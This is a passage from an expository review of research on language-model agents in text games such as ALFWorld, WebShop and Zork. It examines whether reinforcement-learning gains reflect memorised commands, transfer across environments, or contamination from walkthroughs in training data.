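Training raised all four models' scores on the original game, but when symbols replaced the commands, each trained model scored lower than its untrained version. When "go to" became "navigate to", trained models kept entering "go to" even after repeated error messages. The untrained models almost never entered commands that the game no longer accepted. Changing the words did less harm in ScienceWorld, a set of text games about school science. The trained Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 82.2 to 53.0 with synonyms, still above the untrained model's 41.9.

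To measure the attachment to old names directly, Gu, Li and colleagues offered both names at once, with identical effects. Suppose that an agent uses the original name $a_k$ times and the synonym $b_k$ times in task $k$. Its interface reliance is the geometric mean, over all $K$ tasks, of the ratio between the two counts, with 1 added to each count to avoid dividing by zero:

$$\text{IR} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k+1}{b_k+1}\right)^{1/K}.$$

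An agent with no preference between the old and new names scores about 1. If an agent used only the old name, nine times, in one task and used both names equally in another, it would score $\sqrt{10 \times 1}$, or about 3.2. In ALFWorld, the trained Gemma 3 4B scored 4.37, and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on a different set of trajectories scored 15.5. The trained Qwen3 14B scored only 1.13, even though it had lost 11 points when synonyms replaced the old names. An agent may therefore have little preference when both names work and still do worse when the old one is removed.

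### Asked for a novel, shown a book

In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) reworded only ALFWorld's task instructions, leaving the game's text and commands unchanged. An agent told to put "a novel in the end table" still sees a "book" and a "sidetable" in the game. One agent, Qwen2.5 7B trained on ALFWorld with the reinforcement learning method GiGPO, completed 95.8 per cent of tasks with the original instructions, 89.2 per cent when the rewording kept the object names, and 12.1 per cent when it replaced them with synonyms.

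Bad paraphrases can't explain much of this drop. Three people checked a sample of 328 rewordings, and after reviewing the disagreements, Kim and colleagues judged that 97.3 per cent had kept the meaning. (The stranger synonyms included "cackleberry" for an egg.)

The agents hadn't forgotten the words either. Given a full list of the game's labels, the trained 7B models matched synonyms to the right label nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for guessing. During play, though, they often saw the book and didn't take it. Kim and colleagues point out that the player can't be sure the book is the right object, because something labelled "novel" might still be in an unopened drawer.

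They then wrote a program that replaces a synonym in the instruction with the closest label seen so far, once a better match seems unlikely to turn up. With this program and no further training, the GiGPO agent's success with synonyms rose from 12.1 to 57.6 per cent. Most of its skill at the task was intact, but it had not connected the instruction with the object in front of it. An agent that fails a rewording test may therefore still know what the words mean but not use that meaning when choosing what to do.

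### Was the weakness there before training?

A lower score after rewording is evidence of memorising only if the agent loses more than it would have without training on the game, because new names can make a task harder by themselves. *ALIAS* (2026) shows this in a study of models that write formal specifications of software. Renaming the terms in a task lowered correctness by 4.9 percentage points for one model and 1.3 for another, even on tasks the models had never seen.

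Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, trained small language models on TextWorld Commonsense, always presenting the goal, the observation and the possible actions in one format. Training raised the success rate of two of the models from at most 45 per cent to over 90 per cent. When the same information was paraphrased in natural language, success fell by more than 30 per cent. Training on one format also barely improved accuracy on questions about which object suits a household task, from 48.7 to 49.0 per cent.

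Inside the smallest model, two different situations in the same format had almost identical vectors (cosine similarity 0.99), while the same situation in two formats had a similarity of only 0.38. These figures were the same before reinforcement learning, so overfitting during training had not caused the problem, but training had not fixed it either. Aissi and colleagues then added a loss that pulls together the vectors for the same situation in different formats. In a format that neither model had trained on, the smallest model with this loss succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for one trained on four formats without it. Its accuracy on the household questions also rose to 63.2 per cent.

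The results for untrained models in Kim and colleagues' experiment raise the same doubt about the GiGPO agent. With synonyms, the agent's score fell from 89.2 to 12.1 per cent, about a seventh of the original. Qwen2.5 7B, the model it was trained from, had no training on ALFWorld, and its score fell from 46.4 to 5.9 per cent, about an eighth of the original.

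## Language models trained by reinforcement learning and tested elsewhere

A DRRN starts with random weights, so whatever it knows about keys and lanterns it must have learned from the games it played. A pretrained language model has read about keys and lanterns long before its first game. If it plays an unfamiliar game well, it may be using knowledge it already had. To find out what reinforcement learning added, researchers test the same model on the target before and after it trains on the source. The gain from source $s$ to target $t$ is

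$$\Delta(s,t) = P_s(t) - P_0(t),$$

where $P_0(t)$ is the pretrained model's score on the target and $P_s(t)$ is its score after reinforcement learning on the source. If $\Delta(s,s)$ is large and the gains elsewhere are close to zero, the new skill fits only one environment. The model need not have memorised any trajectory. It may have learned which commands the environment accepts and how to read its replies, which is real knowledge that doesn't apply anywhere else. A negative gain means that training damaged something the model could do before, as training on Zork I seems to have damaged RoBERTa's grasp of word meanings.

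Researchers often train these agents with a method called GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If the attempts earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, attempt $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58. GRPO gives every command in an attempt the same weight, so it reinforces a sensible plan and a habit that worked by luck equally.

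### A new room or a new environment

ALFWorld has two sets of test games. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the "seen" games as keeping the room types from training but changing the layout, and the "unseen" games as having new room types or new layouts. Both sets use the same commands and style of reply as the training games, so an unseen room is a much smaller change than an unseen environment, such as an online shop.

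Language models perform well in new rooms. In *STATE2STATE*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld. Its success rate rose from 35.7 to 86.4 per cent on test games more like the training games, and from 31.3 to 85.8 per cent on less familiar ones. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 91.4 per cent on the more familiar games and 93.3 per cent on the less familiar ones. These agents cannot have relied on memorised routes through particular rooms.

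The gap between the two scores can be wider. In ScienceWorld, reinforcement learning alone brought the smaller model to 51.0 per cent on familiar kinds of task and 48.3 per cent on less familiar ones. When the model first imitated 200 successful trajectories from a stronger model, the same reinforcement learning brought it to 65.0 and 51.8 per cent, a gain of 14 points on familiar tasks but only 3.5 on the others.

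Lei and colleagues also trained the smaller model on ScienceWorld's tasks before training it on ALFWorld. It averaged 86.9 per cent on ALFWorld, compared with 86.1 without the earlier training. A different kind of practice in ScienceWorld helped more. A program explored at random and recorded the observations it reached, and the model then had to reach a chosen observation from the same starting point. After this practice and the usual training on ALFWorld, the model averaged 89.4 per cent, or about nine more successes in 274 games than with ALFWorld training alone. All these agents trained on ALFWorld before the test, so the scores measure the benefit of earlier training in ScienceWorld, not zero-shot play.

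Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 40,000 ALFWorld trajectories to predict the game's reply to each command, and it got 99.9 per cent of the replies exactly right. Other language models then played inside this simulation, and the researchers replayed the models' commands in the real game. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed commands divided by the same models' success rate when they played the real game directly. It averaged 0.94 on the seen games and 0.96 on the unseen ones.

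They conclude that the model learned how the world changes and did not merely memorise layouts. The evidence supports this, but the model never had to discover what was in the new rooms. Before each game it received a full list of where everything was, including things the player couldn't see, such as a mug inside a closed cabinet. When the player opened the cabinet, the model could copy its contents from the list, whereas a player has to search for the mug and decide what to do with it. The result therefore shows that the model knows ALFWorld's rules, which are the same in every room, but provides little evidence about how well it would choose actions. In TextWorld, where the model had no such list, only 70.6 per cent of its replies matched exactly, though TextWorld can also word the same event in several ways.

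### Five environments, one at a time

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested the larger change. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on one environment at a time, using GRPO, and tested them on five. Apart from ALFWorld, these were WebShop (buying a suitable product from a simulated online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with the help of a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items from Minecraft) and BabyAI (carrying out instructions in a small grid world). The 7B model's average scores over eight attempts at each task, out of 100, were:

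| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

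Training on ALFWorld raised the ALFWorld score by 65.4 points and scores in the other environments by an average of 3.1. Averaged over the five training environments, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained on and 3.4 in the others, while the 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3.

The average changes are small, but some individual changes are large. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points but lowered the ALFWorld score by nearly 10. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score by 18.3 points.

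### Background knowledge and lists of actions

Training on SearchQA improved performance on WebShop, plausibly because both involve searching. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping instruction into the search box and picks an unsuitable product. The model trained on SearchQA searches for the key details and finds the right one. This skill carries over between environments, but it doesn't depend on knowing any new words.

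They attribute the drop in WebShop score after training on BabyAI to BabyAI's list of available actions, which none of the other four environments provides. They think the agent comes to depend on the list during training and then fails to produce valid actions without it. If so, a supplied list can harm performance in later environments as well as make a game easier to memorise. But the other scores do not fit this explanation well. The 7B model trained on BabyAI improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, neither of which lists the actions. The 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, although its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Training on BabyAI with the list hidden would test the explanation directly.

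Training elsewhere also helped on some targets more than others. It raised the 7B model's BabyAI score by an average of 10.6 points, but lowered its ALFWorld score by 1.4 and left SearchQA unchanged. Xi and colleagues suggest that skills transfer more readily to BabyAI and TextCraft because these require little background knowledge. They attribute the difficulty of ALFWorld and SearchQA to strict command checking and sparse feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command.

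This cannot be the full explanation, because they classify TextCraft and ALFWorld identically on all five features they compare, including strict checking, sparse rewards and the need for world knowledge. The unhelpful error message may matter more than these features. BabyAI's list may also matter, since an agent that can read its options doesn't have to guess how to phrase them. Without BabyAI as a target, the 7B model's average gain elsewhere falls from 3.4 points to 1.7, but the 3B model's barely changes, so the list is at most part of the explanation.

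### Harder tasks and a second environment

Skills carried over much better within a single environment. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones, according to how often the untrained 7B model succeeded, and trained the model on one group at a time. Its scores on the hard test tasks were:

| Training tasks | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
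|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 10.4 | 16.0 | 21.4 | 47.9 |
| Easy | 77.5 | 21.1 | 47.4 | 89.7 | 76.1 |
| Hard | 81.4 | 27.0 | 57.3 | 94.6 | 77.9 |

Practice on easy tasks gave over 90 per cent of the improvement that practice on hard tasks gave in WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, and 64 per cent in SearchQA. Memorising solutions to the easy tasks would not have produced these gains. But the easy and hard tasks share their commands and replies, so part of the improvement may come from learning to use the environment at all.

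Xi and colleagues also recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, which they found worked best in most cases. By their overall scores, this order was the best of the five training schedules in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

They next trained the 7B model on one environment and then on a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model forgot little, losing an average of 2 points in the first environment. When it went from WebShop to TextCraft, its WebShop score stayed at about 86 and its TextCraft score reached 82.5, compared with 80.9 for training on TextCraft alone. But in 15 of the 20 pairs, it scored lower in the second environment than a model trained only there, and the average difference was −2.3 points. The worst case was BabyAI after ALFWorld, at 75.6 instead of 88.8. Xi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a model trained on two environments in turn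 generally does at least as well in the second as one trained only there. The earlier training may still have helped the model learn faster, but final scores don't measure learning speed.

The order of training also affected the model's performance in environments it had not trained on. It scored 40.6 on TextCraft after training on BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after training on them in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI is a good environment to train on before SearchQA because it gives detailed feedback, while feedback in SearchQA is scarce.

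Training on all five environments, mixed or in sequence, gave good scores in all of them. This is useful for building a capable agent, but it leaves no unseen environment to test it in, and a model that had learned five separate sets of habits would score equally well.

### When training makes an agent worse elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and found losses instead of small gains. They used ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The model could hardly score in two of these at first, so they prepared it with some reinforcement learning on WebShop and then with example trajectories from every environment except Sokoban. They then trained the prepared model on each environment separately and tested it on the other three. All twelve of these scores fell,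 by an average of about 4 points.

The preparation may explain why these results differ from those of Xi and colleagues, since the shopping score of a model that has just learned to shop can fall further than that of a model that never learned. But the Sokoban scores fell too, and the preparation included no Sokoban. The two studies also used different models. All had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that now do best on text games.

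The model could get worse even at an environment similar to the one it was trained on. ScienceWorld's tasks resemble ALFWorld's, since both involve moving between rooms and handling objects. Yet training on ALFWorld lowered the ScienceWorld score from 18.0 to 10.0, while training on Sokoban lowered it only to 13.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that training does less damage when the observations are long and the tasks need long plans, and ALFWorld has the shortest observations of the four environments. Four are too few to establish this, as they acknowledge, because many other properties could produce the same ranking.

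They tested part of the idea by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the room might contain a monitor displaying a shopping page. The task and the correct actions stayed the same. After ordinary training on WebShop, the prepared model scored 17.0 in ALFWorld, down from 21.9. With irrelevant text in its training, it scored 25.8. Some of the original loss therefore probably came from the model relying on the usual appearance of a WebShop page. The added text had a weaker effect when the model was trained on ALFWorld, raising its ScienceWorld score from 10.0 to 12.5 but making no difference in WebShop.

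Liu and colleagues also compared agents that reasoned in words before each command with agents that entered the command directly. The clearest results come from the model whose only preparation was a little training on WebShop, where it scored 34.4. After training on ALFWorld, the agent that reasoned scored 73.0 on ALFWorld and 15.2 on WebShop, while the agent that didn't reason scored 77.0 and 0.8.

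The lack of reasoning alone cannot explain the 0.8, because an agent trained on Sokoban without reasoning still scored 17.2 in WebShop. Combining ALFWorld training with no reasoning left the agent almost unable to shop. Like a DRRN, this agent had learned to go straight from an observation to a command, and its excellent score in ALFWorld did not reveal the damage. Reasoning did not always help, though, as agents trained on WebShop did better in Sokoban without it.

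### From puzzles to household tasks

*CAST* moves agents between environments that share almost no vocabulary. Its agents, based on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, train on Sokoban, Minesweeper or Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles to clear a path for a red car. They then play ALFWorld and WebShop with no further training. An agent cannot memorise anything about fridges or sofas from Sokoban, or learn what those words mean, so any gain must come from something more general, such as planning, checking or making good use of several turns.

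The training method adds a score for each move to the usual reward for winning. A program that can solve the puzzle calculates $N(s)$, the smallest number of moves needed to win from position $s$. A move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ then earns

$$N(s_t) - N(s_{t+1}).$$

A move that brings the solution one step closer earns 1, a move that makes no progress earns 0, and a move that lengthens the solution earns a negative score. In Minesweeper, $N$ is the smallest number of reveals needed to clear all the safe squares. The method shrinks extreme scores and gives the result a small weight in training. Scoring each move avoids giving every command in an attempt the same credit, as GRPO does.

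Without training on puzzles, the model succeeded in 30.2 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 18.8 per cent of WebShop tasks. The table compares agents trained with the solver's scores and agents trained by DAPO, the same method without those scores. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Trained on | ALFWorld, DAPO | ALFWorld, CAST | WebShop, DAPO | WebShop, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
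| Sokoban | 37.3 | 38.4 | 17.5 | 23.2 |
| Minesweeper | 35.2 | 33.9 | 18.8 | 25.1 |
| Rush Hour | 18.6 | 41.4 | 13.6 | 19.7 |
| Average | 30.4 | 37.9 | 16.6 | 22.7 |

In WebShop, agents trained with the solver's scores did about 6 points better than those trained without them, whichever puzzle they had trained on. In ALFWorld, the scores' advantage came entirely from Rush Hour, where training without them made the agent much worse than the untrained model. Training on Sokoban or Minesweeper improved ALFWorld play by a few points with or without the solver.

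One published example suggests what carried over from Sokoban. Asked for a walnut sofa table, the untrained model buys a brown one after three steps. The model trained on Sokoban opens an unsuitable table, goes back, adds "walnut" to its search, and selects the walnut finish before buying. A careless push in Sokoban can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so training on it may encourage checking before acting, though a single example cannot establish that. Familiarity with the set-up may also have helped, since the puzzles and the test environments use the same loop of observation, reasoning and one command per turn. In WebShop this familiarity was evidently not enough, because the DAPO agents had it too and did no better than the untrained model.

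The ALFWorld test used the "seen" games, but the rooms were new to these agents, which had never trained in ALFWorld. The test also listed the valid commands at every turn. This matters more, because the agents did not have to learn ALFWorld's commands, which may be much of what direct training teaches. Even with this help, practice on puzzles added about 8 points on average, while direct training on ALFWorld added more than 50 points for the similar model that Lei and colleagues used.

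### Jericho agents that still train and test on one game

Some 2026 work with Jericho still tests an agent on the game it was trained on. Xiong and colleagues train their PriorZero agent, including the language model that guides its planning, separately on each of four games. After every 2,000 updates to the planner, the language model receives 200 updates that favour commands that turned out better than the planner predicted.

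These scores can show that a language model is useful for learning a particular game. Xiong and colleagues describe an agent that keeps walking north into a closet and back out, although the observation indicates that the hallway is to the west. The planning part still gives more weight to north, but the language model gives much more weight to west, and combining the two breaks the loop. The language model helps here because it can read the description, whereas a table would need to have already learned the value of going west.

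The final scores do not show what the language model learned during training. Xiong and colleagues also ran a version with the language model frozen. The agent got useful early guidance from it, especially in Zork I, but then levelled off below the full agent. The full agent's later improvement might come from a better general sense of how to play adventure games, or from facts about one game, such as which way to go from a certain room. The model may also have known some of those facts from walkthroughs in its earlier training data. To separate these possibilities, researchers could use the language model trained on Zork I to rate commands in a different Jericho game and compare it with the frozen model there, but Xiong and colleagues did not try this.

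The agent in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* learns from a memory of its earlier play and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Improvement over repeated attempts at one game shows that the memory is useful, but the agent could improve just by recording which commands worked in which rooms. Whether it has learned more than that is easier to study because the memory is separate from the model. Researchers could give the agent its memory of one game when it starts another, then compare its first episode with that of an agent whose memory is empty. They could also read the memory to see whether the entries that helped describe general tactics or particular rooms.

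## Language models that may already know the game

A language model can memorise Zork without playing it, because the game's maps, much of its text and many walkthroughs are on the web. A model that learned a walkthrough in pretraining already knows what a memorising DRRN takes thousands of episodes to learn. Researchers call a test contaminated when a model's training data includes the test or its answers.

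A contaminated test on Zork can look zero-shot because the model hasn't been trained on the game's rewards, even though it has already seen text about the game. Comparing its Zork scores before and after reinforcement learning on other games only partly solves this, because that training could make the model better at using a memorised Zork walkthrough.

### Asking for the walkthrough

The simplest way to check whether a model already knows a game is to ask it. In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to describe Zork I. Its summary was roughly correct, but it included an evil wizard who isn't in the game. When they asked for the walkthrough, ChatGPT made one up in which the player finds a brass lantern on returning to the mailbox. They concluded that ChatGPT either hadn't been trained on the full walkthrough or had failed to memorise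 it.

A model can fail this check and still remember a good deal of the game, because reciting hundreds of commands on request is harder than recognising the right command when the game prints a familiar room.

Tsai and colleagues then gave ChatGPT the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough and asked where various moves would lead. It correctly answered 75 per cent of the questions about single moves it had just read, but only 29 per cent of those that reversed a move. The researchers took this as a sign of superficial memorising. Some of the reversed questions may have been unfair, because passages in Zork can curve, so going south doesn't always undo going north.

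ChatGPT scored 10 points when choosing from a list of valid actions, about the same as NAIL, which uses hand-written rules. It scored 40 when a person reminded it of its previous action and insisted on an answer whenever it refused to choose. The model dates from 2023, but these results show that a player's score can be a poor measure of how well it knows a game.

### Playing without training as a check

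In *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2025) combined GPT-3.5 with a search that tries out commands in the game before choosing one. To test whether GPT-3.5 already knew the games, they also had it play nine of them with the list of valid actions but no search or training. It scored 0 in Zork I and did badly in most of the others. They inferred that it did not know the walkthroughs, at least with the prompt they used.

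GPT-3.5's low score in Detective is hard to interpret, although a high score would have been a clear warning that it might already know the game. It scored 30 points, far below the 113.7 that random stock commands earn, so not knowing the walkthrough can't be the whole reason. GPT-3.5 always took its most probable command, so it may have got stuck repeating itself.

The search provides better evidence. In the living room of Zork I, GPT-3.5 at first gave a high probability to opening the trap door, although the player had no lantern and would die in the dark below. Any working walkthrough takes the lantern first. GPT-3.5 rated taking the lantern most probable only after the agent had died in the search and the model had written itself a note about the failure. If GPT-3.5 had memorised this part of the walkthrough, it wasn't using that memory.

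### What a low score in Zork leaves open

Gerrits had versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini play Zork I for up to 500 moves. In results from February 2026, the models averaged less than 10 per cent of the 350 available points, and the best scored about 75. Gerrits accepts that the training data may include walkthroughs, but argues that the set-up tests problem-solving rather than memorisation, because the companies hadn't trained the models specifically on Zork and the prompts contained no solution.

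Leaving the solution out of the prompt doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model may have learned the solution in training. The prompts also named the game as Zork, which would help the models recall anything about it from their training data.

Gerrits also suggests that the low scores point to "little to no contamination". But a model could know the walkthrough almost perfectly and still score this badly. Suppose that it recalls each command with 99 per cent accuracy, and that after its first mistake it never scores again. Jericho's walkthrough for Zork I takes up to 400 steps to collect all the points, so the model would finish the game with probability

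$$0.99^{400} \approx 0.02.$$

The model would enter about 97 correct commands on average before its first mistake. Following the walkthrough earns 18 per cent of the points after 50 steps, 29 per cent after 100 and 42 per cent after 200, so the model's average score would be between 19 and 35 per cent. The best result in Gerrits's study, about 21 per cent, is within this range.

One mistake can do this much damage because a walkthrough is written for a particular state of the game. The command "up" at the chimney fails if the player is carrying one object too many. The troll may also survive a blow that killed it in the walkthrough. The player then has to work out, without help from the walkthrough, what has changed and which of the remaining commands still make sense.

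One small test checked whether language models could win a game when given the solution. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* gave each player Zork I's manual, a map and a full guide to winning. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222 points, while a person with the same materials scored the full 350. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely until it reached the chimney carrying a leaflet it should have left behind, and it never recovered. Each model played only once, so the exact scores mean little, but lacking the solution can't explain these failures.

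In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of graphical adventure games, GPT-4o's answers to a quiz suggested that it had prior knowledge of some of the games, and in one case it knew what to do but failed to do it when playing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no such knowledge and played better.

The way a model enters commands can hide its knowledge of a game. Cui and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 4.8 had to type commands as plain text, it often went on to write an imaginary transcript of the rest of the game, which it then treated as fact. It averaged 5.3 per cent on a set of Jericho games with plain text and 38.9 per cent with a tool for submitting one command at a time, although it recalled just as much about the games in both cases.

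Gerrits also notes that Claude Opus 4.5, while lost in the maze, said the maze "has a specific solution" and then planned to drop objects to mark its path. Gerrits finds this contradictory, since a player who knew the solution wouldn't need markers. But Claude may have remembered that walkthroughs give a route without remembering the route itself.

### How the strongest models play now

Gerrits doubted that larger models or more training data would overcome these weaknesses. Later in 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored all 350 points in Zork I in each of five runs.

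That result comes from the current version of TALES, which has 122 tasks in all. Cui and colleagues tested 76 configurations of models on it, with 100 steps per game. They then gave the two strongest models available, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 500 steps in each Jericho game, and blocked the commands for saving and undoing. These are the average percentages of the available points:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Jericho's walkthrough |
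|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 games, 100 steps | 24.9 | 20.0 | 58.2 |
| All 54 games, 500 steps | 66.9 | 57.0 | 95.8 |
| Zork I, 500 steps | 85.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Zork II, 500 steps | 56.9 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Zork III, 500 steps | 100.0 | 91.4 | 100.0 |

In an earlier experiment, o3 scored only 20.9 per cent in Zork I after 1,000 steps. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent in Zork III, or all 7 points, compared with about 1 point for the DRRN with encoders transferred from Zork I.

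A summary of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on the first step of Zork I includes the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". A model can be wrong about this, as ChatGPT was in 2023 when it offered a walkthrough it didn't have, but GPT-6 Astra's score makes the statement believable. An older, weaker sign of contamination is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a grue in its reasoning before the game had printed the word. The grue is famous enough that a model could know about it without knowing how to win.

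Cui and colleagues think GPT-6 Astra differs from earlier models more in how well it recovers than in what it remembers. Earlier models would start a remembered sequence, then die or meet something unexpected and get stuck in a loop. GPT-6 Astra returns to the sequence and finishes it. If they are right, earlier models could have remembered much of the game and still scored low, as the 99 per cent example suggests.

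Recovering from a death requires real understanding, because the model has to work out where it is, check what it has lost and decide which steps to repeat. But this is a different skill from solving the puzzles. A model could score 350 in Zork I by skilfully following solutions that other people found.

Even with memory and recovery combined, GPT-6 Astra didn't reach the maximum score in any run in 29 of the 54 games. In 21 of those 29, the walkthrough reaches it within 500 steps, so either the model hadn't memorised those solutions well enough or it couldn't carry them out.

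### Hints instead of solutions

*TextQuests* compares models playing with and without help on 25 games by Infocom. In one condition the model receives the official hint booklets, called InvisiClues, which contain graded and often cryptic hints rather than a list of commands. The player has up to 500 steps and can return to any earlier point in the game. Progress is the percentage of essential milestones reached, so these figures aren't comparable with the point scores in TALES:

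| Model | Without hints | With hints | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 71.2 | 33.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0 | 18.1 | 6.1 |

These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The hints nearly doubled GPT-5's progress. They would have added little if it had been able to recall complete solutions and use them, so it must have lacked much of the information in the booklets or been unable to retrieve it. Failed retrieval is a serious possibility because the InvisiClues have been on the web for years and may have been in its training data.

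The two weakest models in the table gained far less from the same hints, evidently because they couldn't turn a hint into a series of correct commands. A hint remembered from training would have been no more useful to them.

However, the gain from hints does not measure contamination. A model that remembers the solutions to a third of the puzzles could have the same starting score and the same gain as a model that works out a third itself.

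### Famous games and obscure ones

If memory matters, models should do better in games that people have written about more. The TALES results allow a rough comparison. Jericho's walkthroughs need between 200 and 500 steps to collect all, or nearly all, of the points in 20 games. Two of these, Colossal Cave and Zork I, are among the best-known text games ever written. Twelve are other commercial games by Infocom, and six are much less known: Deephome, Goldilocks is a Fox, The Jewel of Knowledge, Return to Karn, Ludicorp and Monsters of Murdac. The average scores after 500 steps were:

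| Games | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossal Cave and Zork I | 87 | 100 |
| Twelve other Infocom games | 43 | 30 |
| Six lesser-known games | 31 | 27 |

Both models did far better in the two most famous games than in the rest, as we would expect if they had memorised those two especially well. Among the other games, fame made less difference. Claude Opus 5.5 did only slightly better in the other Infocom games than in the obscure ones, and both models scored about 11 per cent in Sorcerer and Spellbreaker, although walkthroughs for these games are easy to find.

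The groups are small, and the games differ in difficulty as well as fame. Jericho's walkthroughs also cover the obscure games, so those games aren't free of contamination.

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by asking models factual questions about four Pokémon games. Two are official releases, and two are fan-made modifications that far less has been written about. All four have similar interfaces and terminology, and the questions are of similar types. Much of the difference between models on the official games disappeared on the modified ones, so part of the models' apparent ranking reflected what they had read. But these questions tested knowledge, and a model that knows fewer facts about a game may still be able to learn them by playing.

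Cui and colleagues also describe GPT-6 Astra playing Break-In, a less documented text game outside TALES, with the built-in hints turned off. In the game, a cockerel guards a chicken coop. At step 177, the model reasoned that a cockerel has a prominent red comb and connected this with a red hat. It put the hat on at step 217, and 14 steps later the cockerel inspected the player's head and let the player in.

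They argue that a model recalling a walkthrough could not show this kind of abstraction. That is slightly too strong, since a model that half remembered the solution could give the same explanation. Still, the model stated the link between comb and hat well before acting on it, which is much better evidence of understanding than scoring another point in Zork.

### New games, altered maps and moved objects

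The surest way to avoid contamination is to write a new game after the model's training ends. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* (2026), describes a private game with ten rooms, three keys and a room that rotates when the player turns a crank. An agent using Claude Opus 5 was the first to solve it, which is direct evidence that a model can finish a small game without a published walkthrough.

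Cui and colleagues point out that any game, even a new one, can enter the next round of training data once someone publishes transcripts of it. James had been writing about the tests since April 2026, and the post on the winning run explains how the crank puzzle works. Cui and colleagues have themselves released 47,022 records of play. For games with restrictive licences they publish only the commands and scores, but the commands of a winning run are a walkthrough. They propose creating games at the time of the test, with one model writing the game, another playing it and a person between them.

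A low score on a new game may only mean that the game is harder than the old ones. An altered version of Zork I would be closer in difficulty to the original. Researchers could move the lantern from the living room to the attic, change which passages connect the underground rooms, or redraw the maze, then update the descriptions and check that the game can still be won. Renaming objects and commands would not be enough, because the same plan would still work.

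As with rewording, the change itself could make the game harder, so the researchers would also need scores from players who have never seen Zork. If $M$ is the model's score and $N$ the newcomers' average, the advantage that the model gets from knowing the original is roughly

$$(M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{altered}}) - (N_{\text{original}} - N_{\text{altered}}).$$

Suppose the model scores 90 per cent in the original game and 50 per cent in the altered one, while newcomers score 30 and 25 per cent. The model loses 40 points and the newcomers lose 5, so about 35 points of the model's original score depended on knowing where things were.

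A model that begins by following the old walkthrough but recovers well might lose very little. The researchers should therefore also count the commands that make sense only in the original game, such as "take lantern" in a living room that no longer contains one. A player relying on memory would probably enter that command, even though nothing in the text gives a reason to.

Moving a game's objects to new places tests only whether a model remembers where things are. In Zork I, a cyclops runs away when the player says "Odysseus", and a model that remembers this can use it wherever the cyclops is. To remove that advantage, the researchers would have to change the puzzle itself, for example by making the cyclops fear a different name and placing a clue to that name elsewhere in the game. The model would then have to find the clue and understand what it was for.
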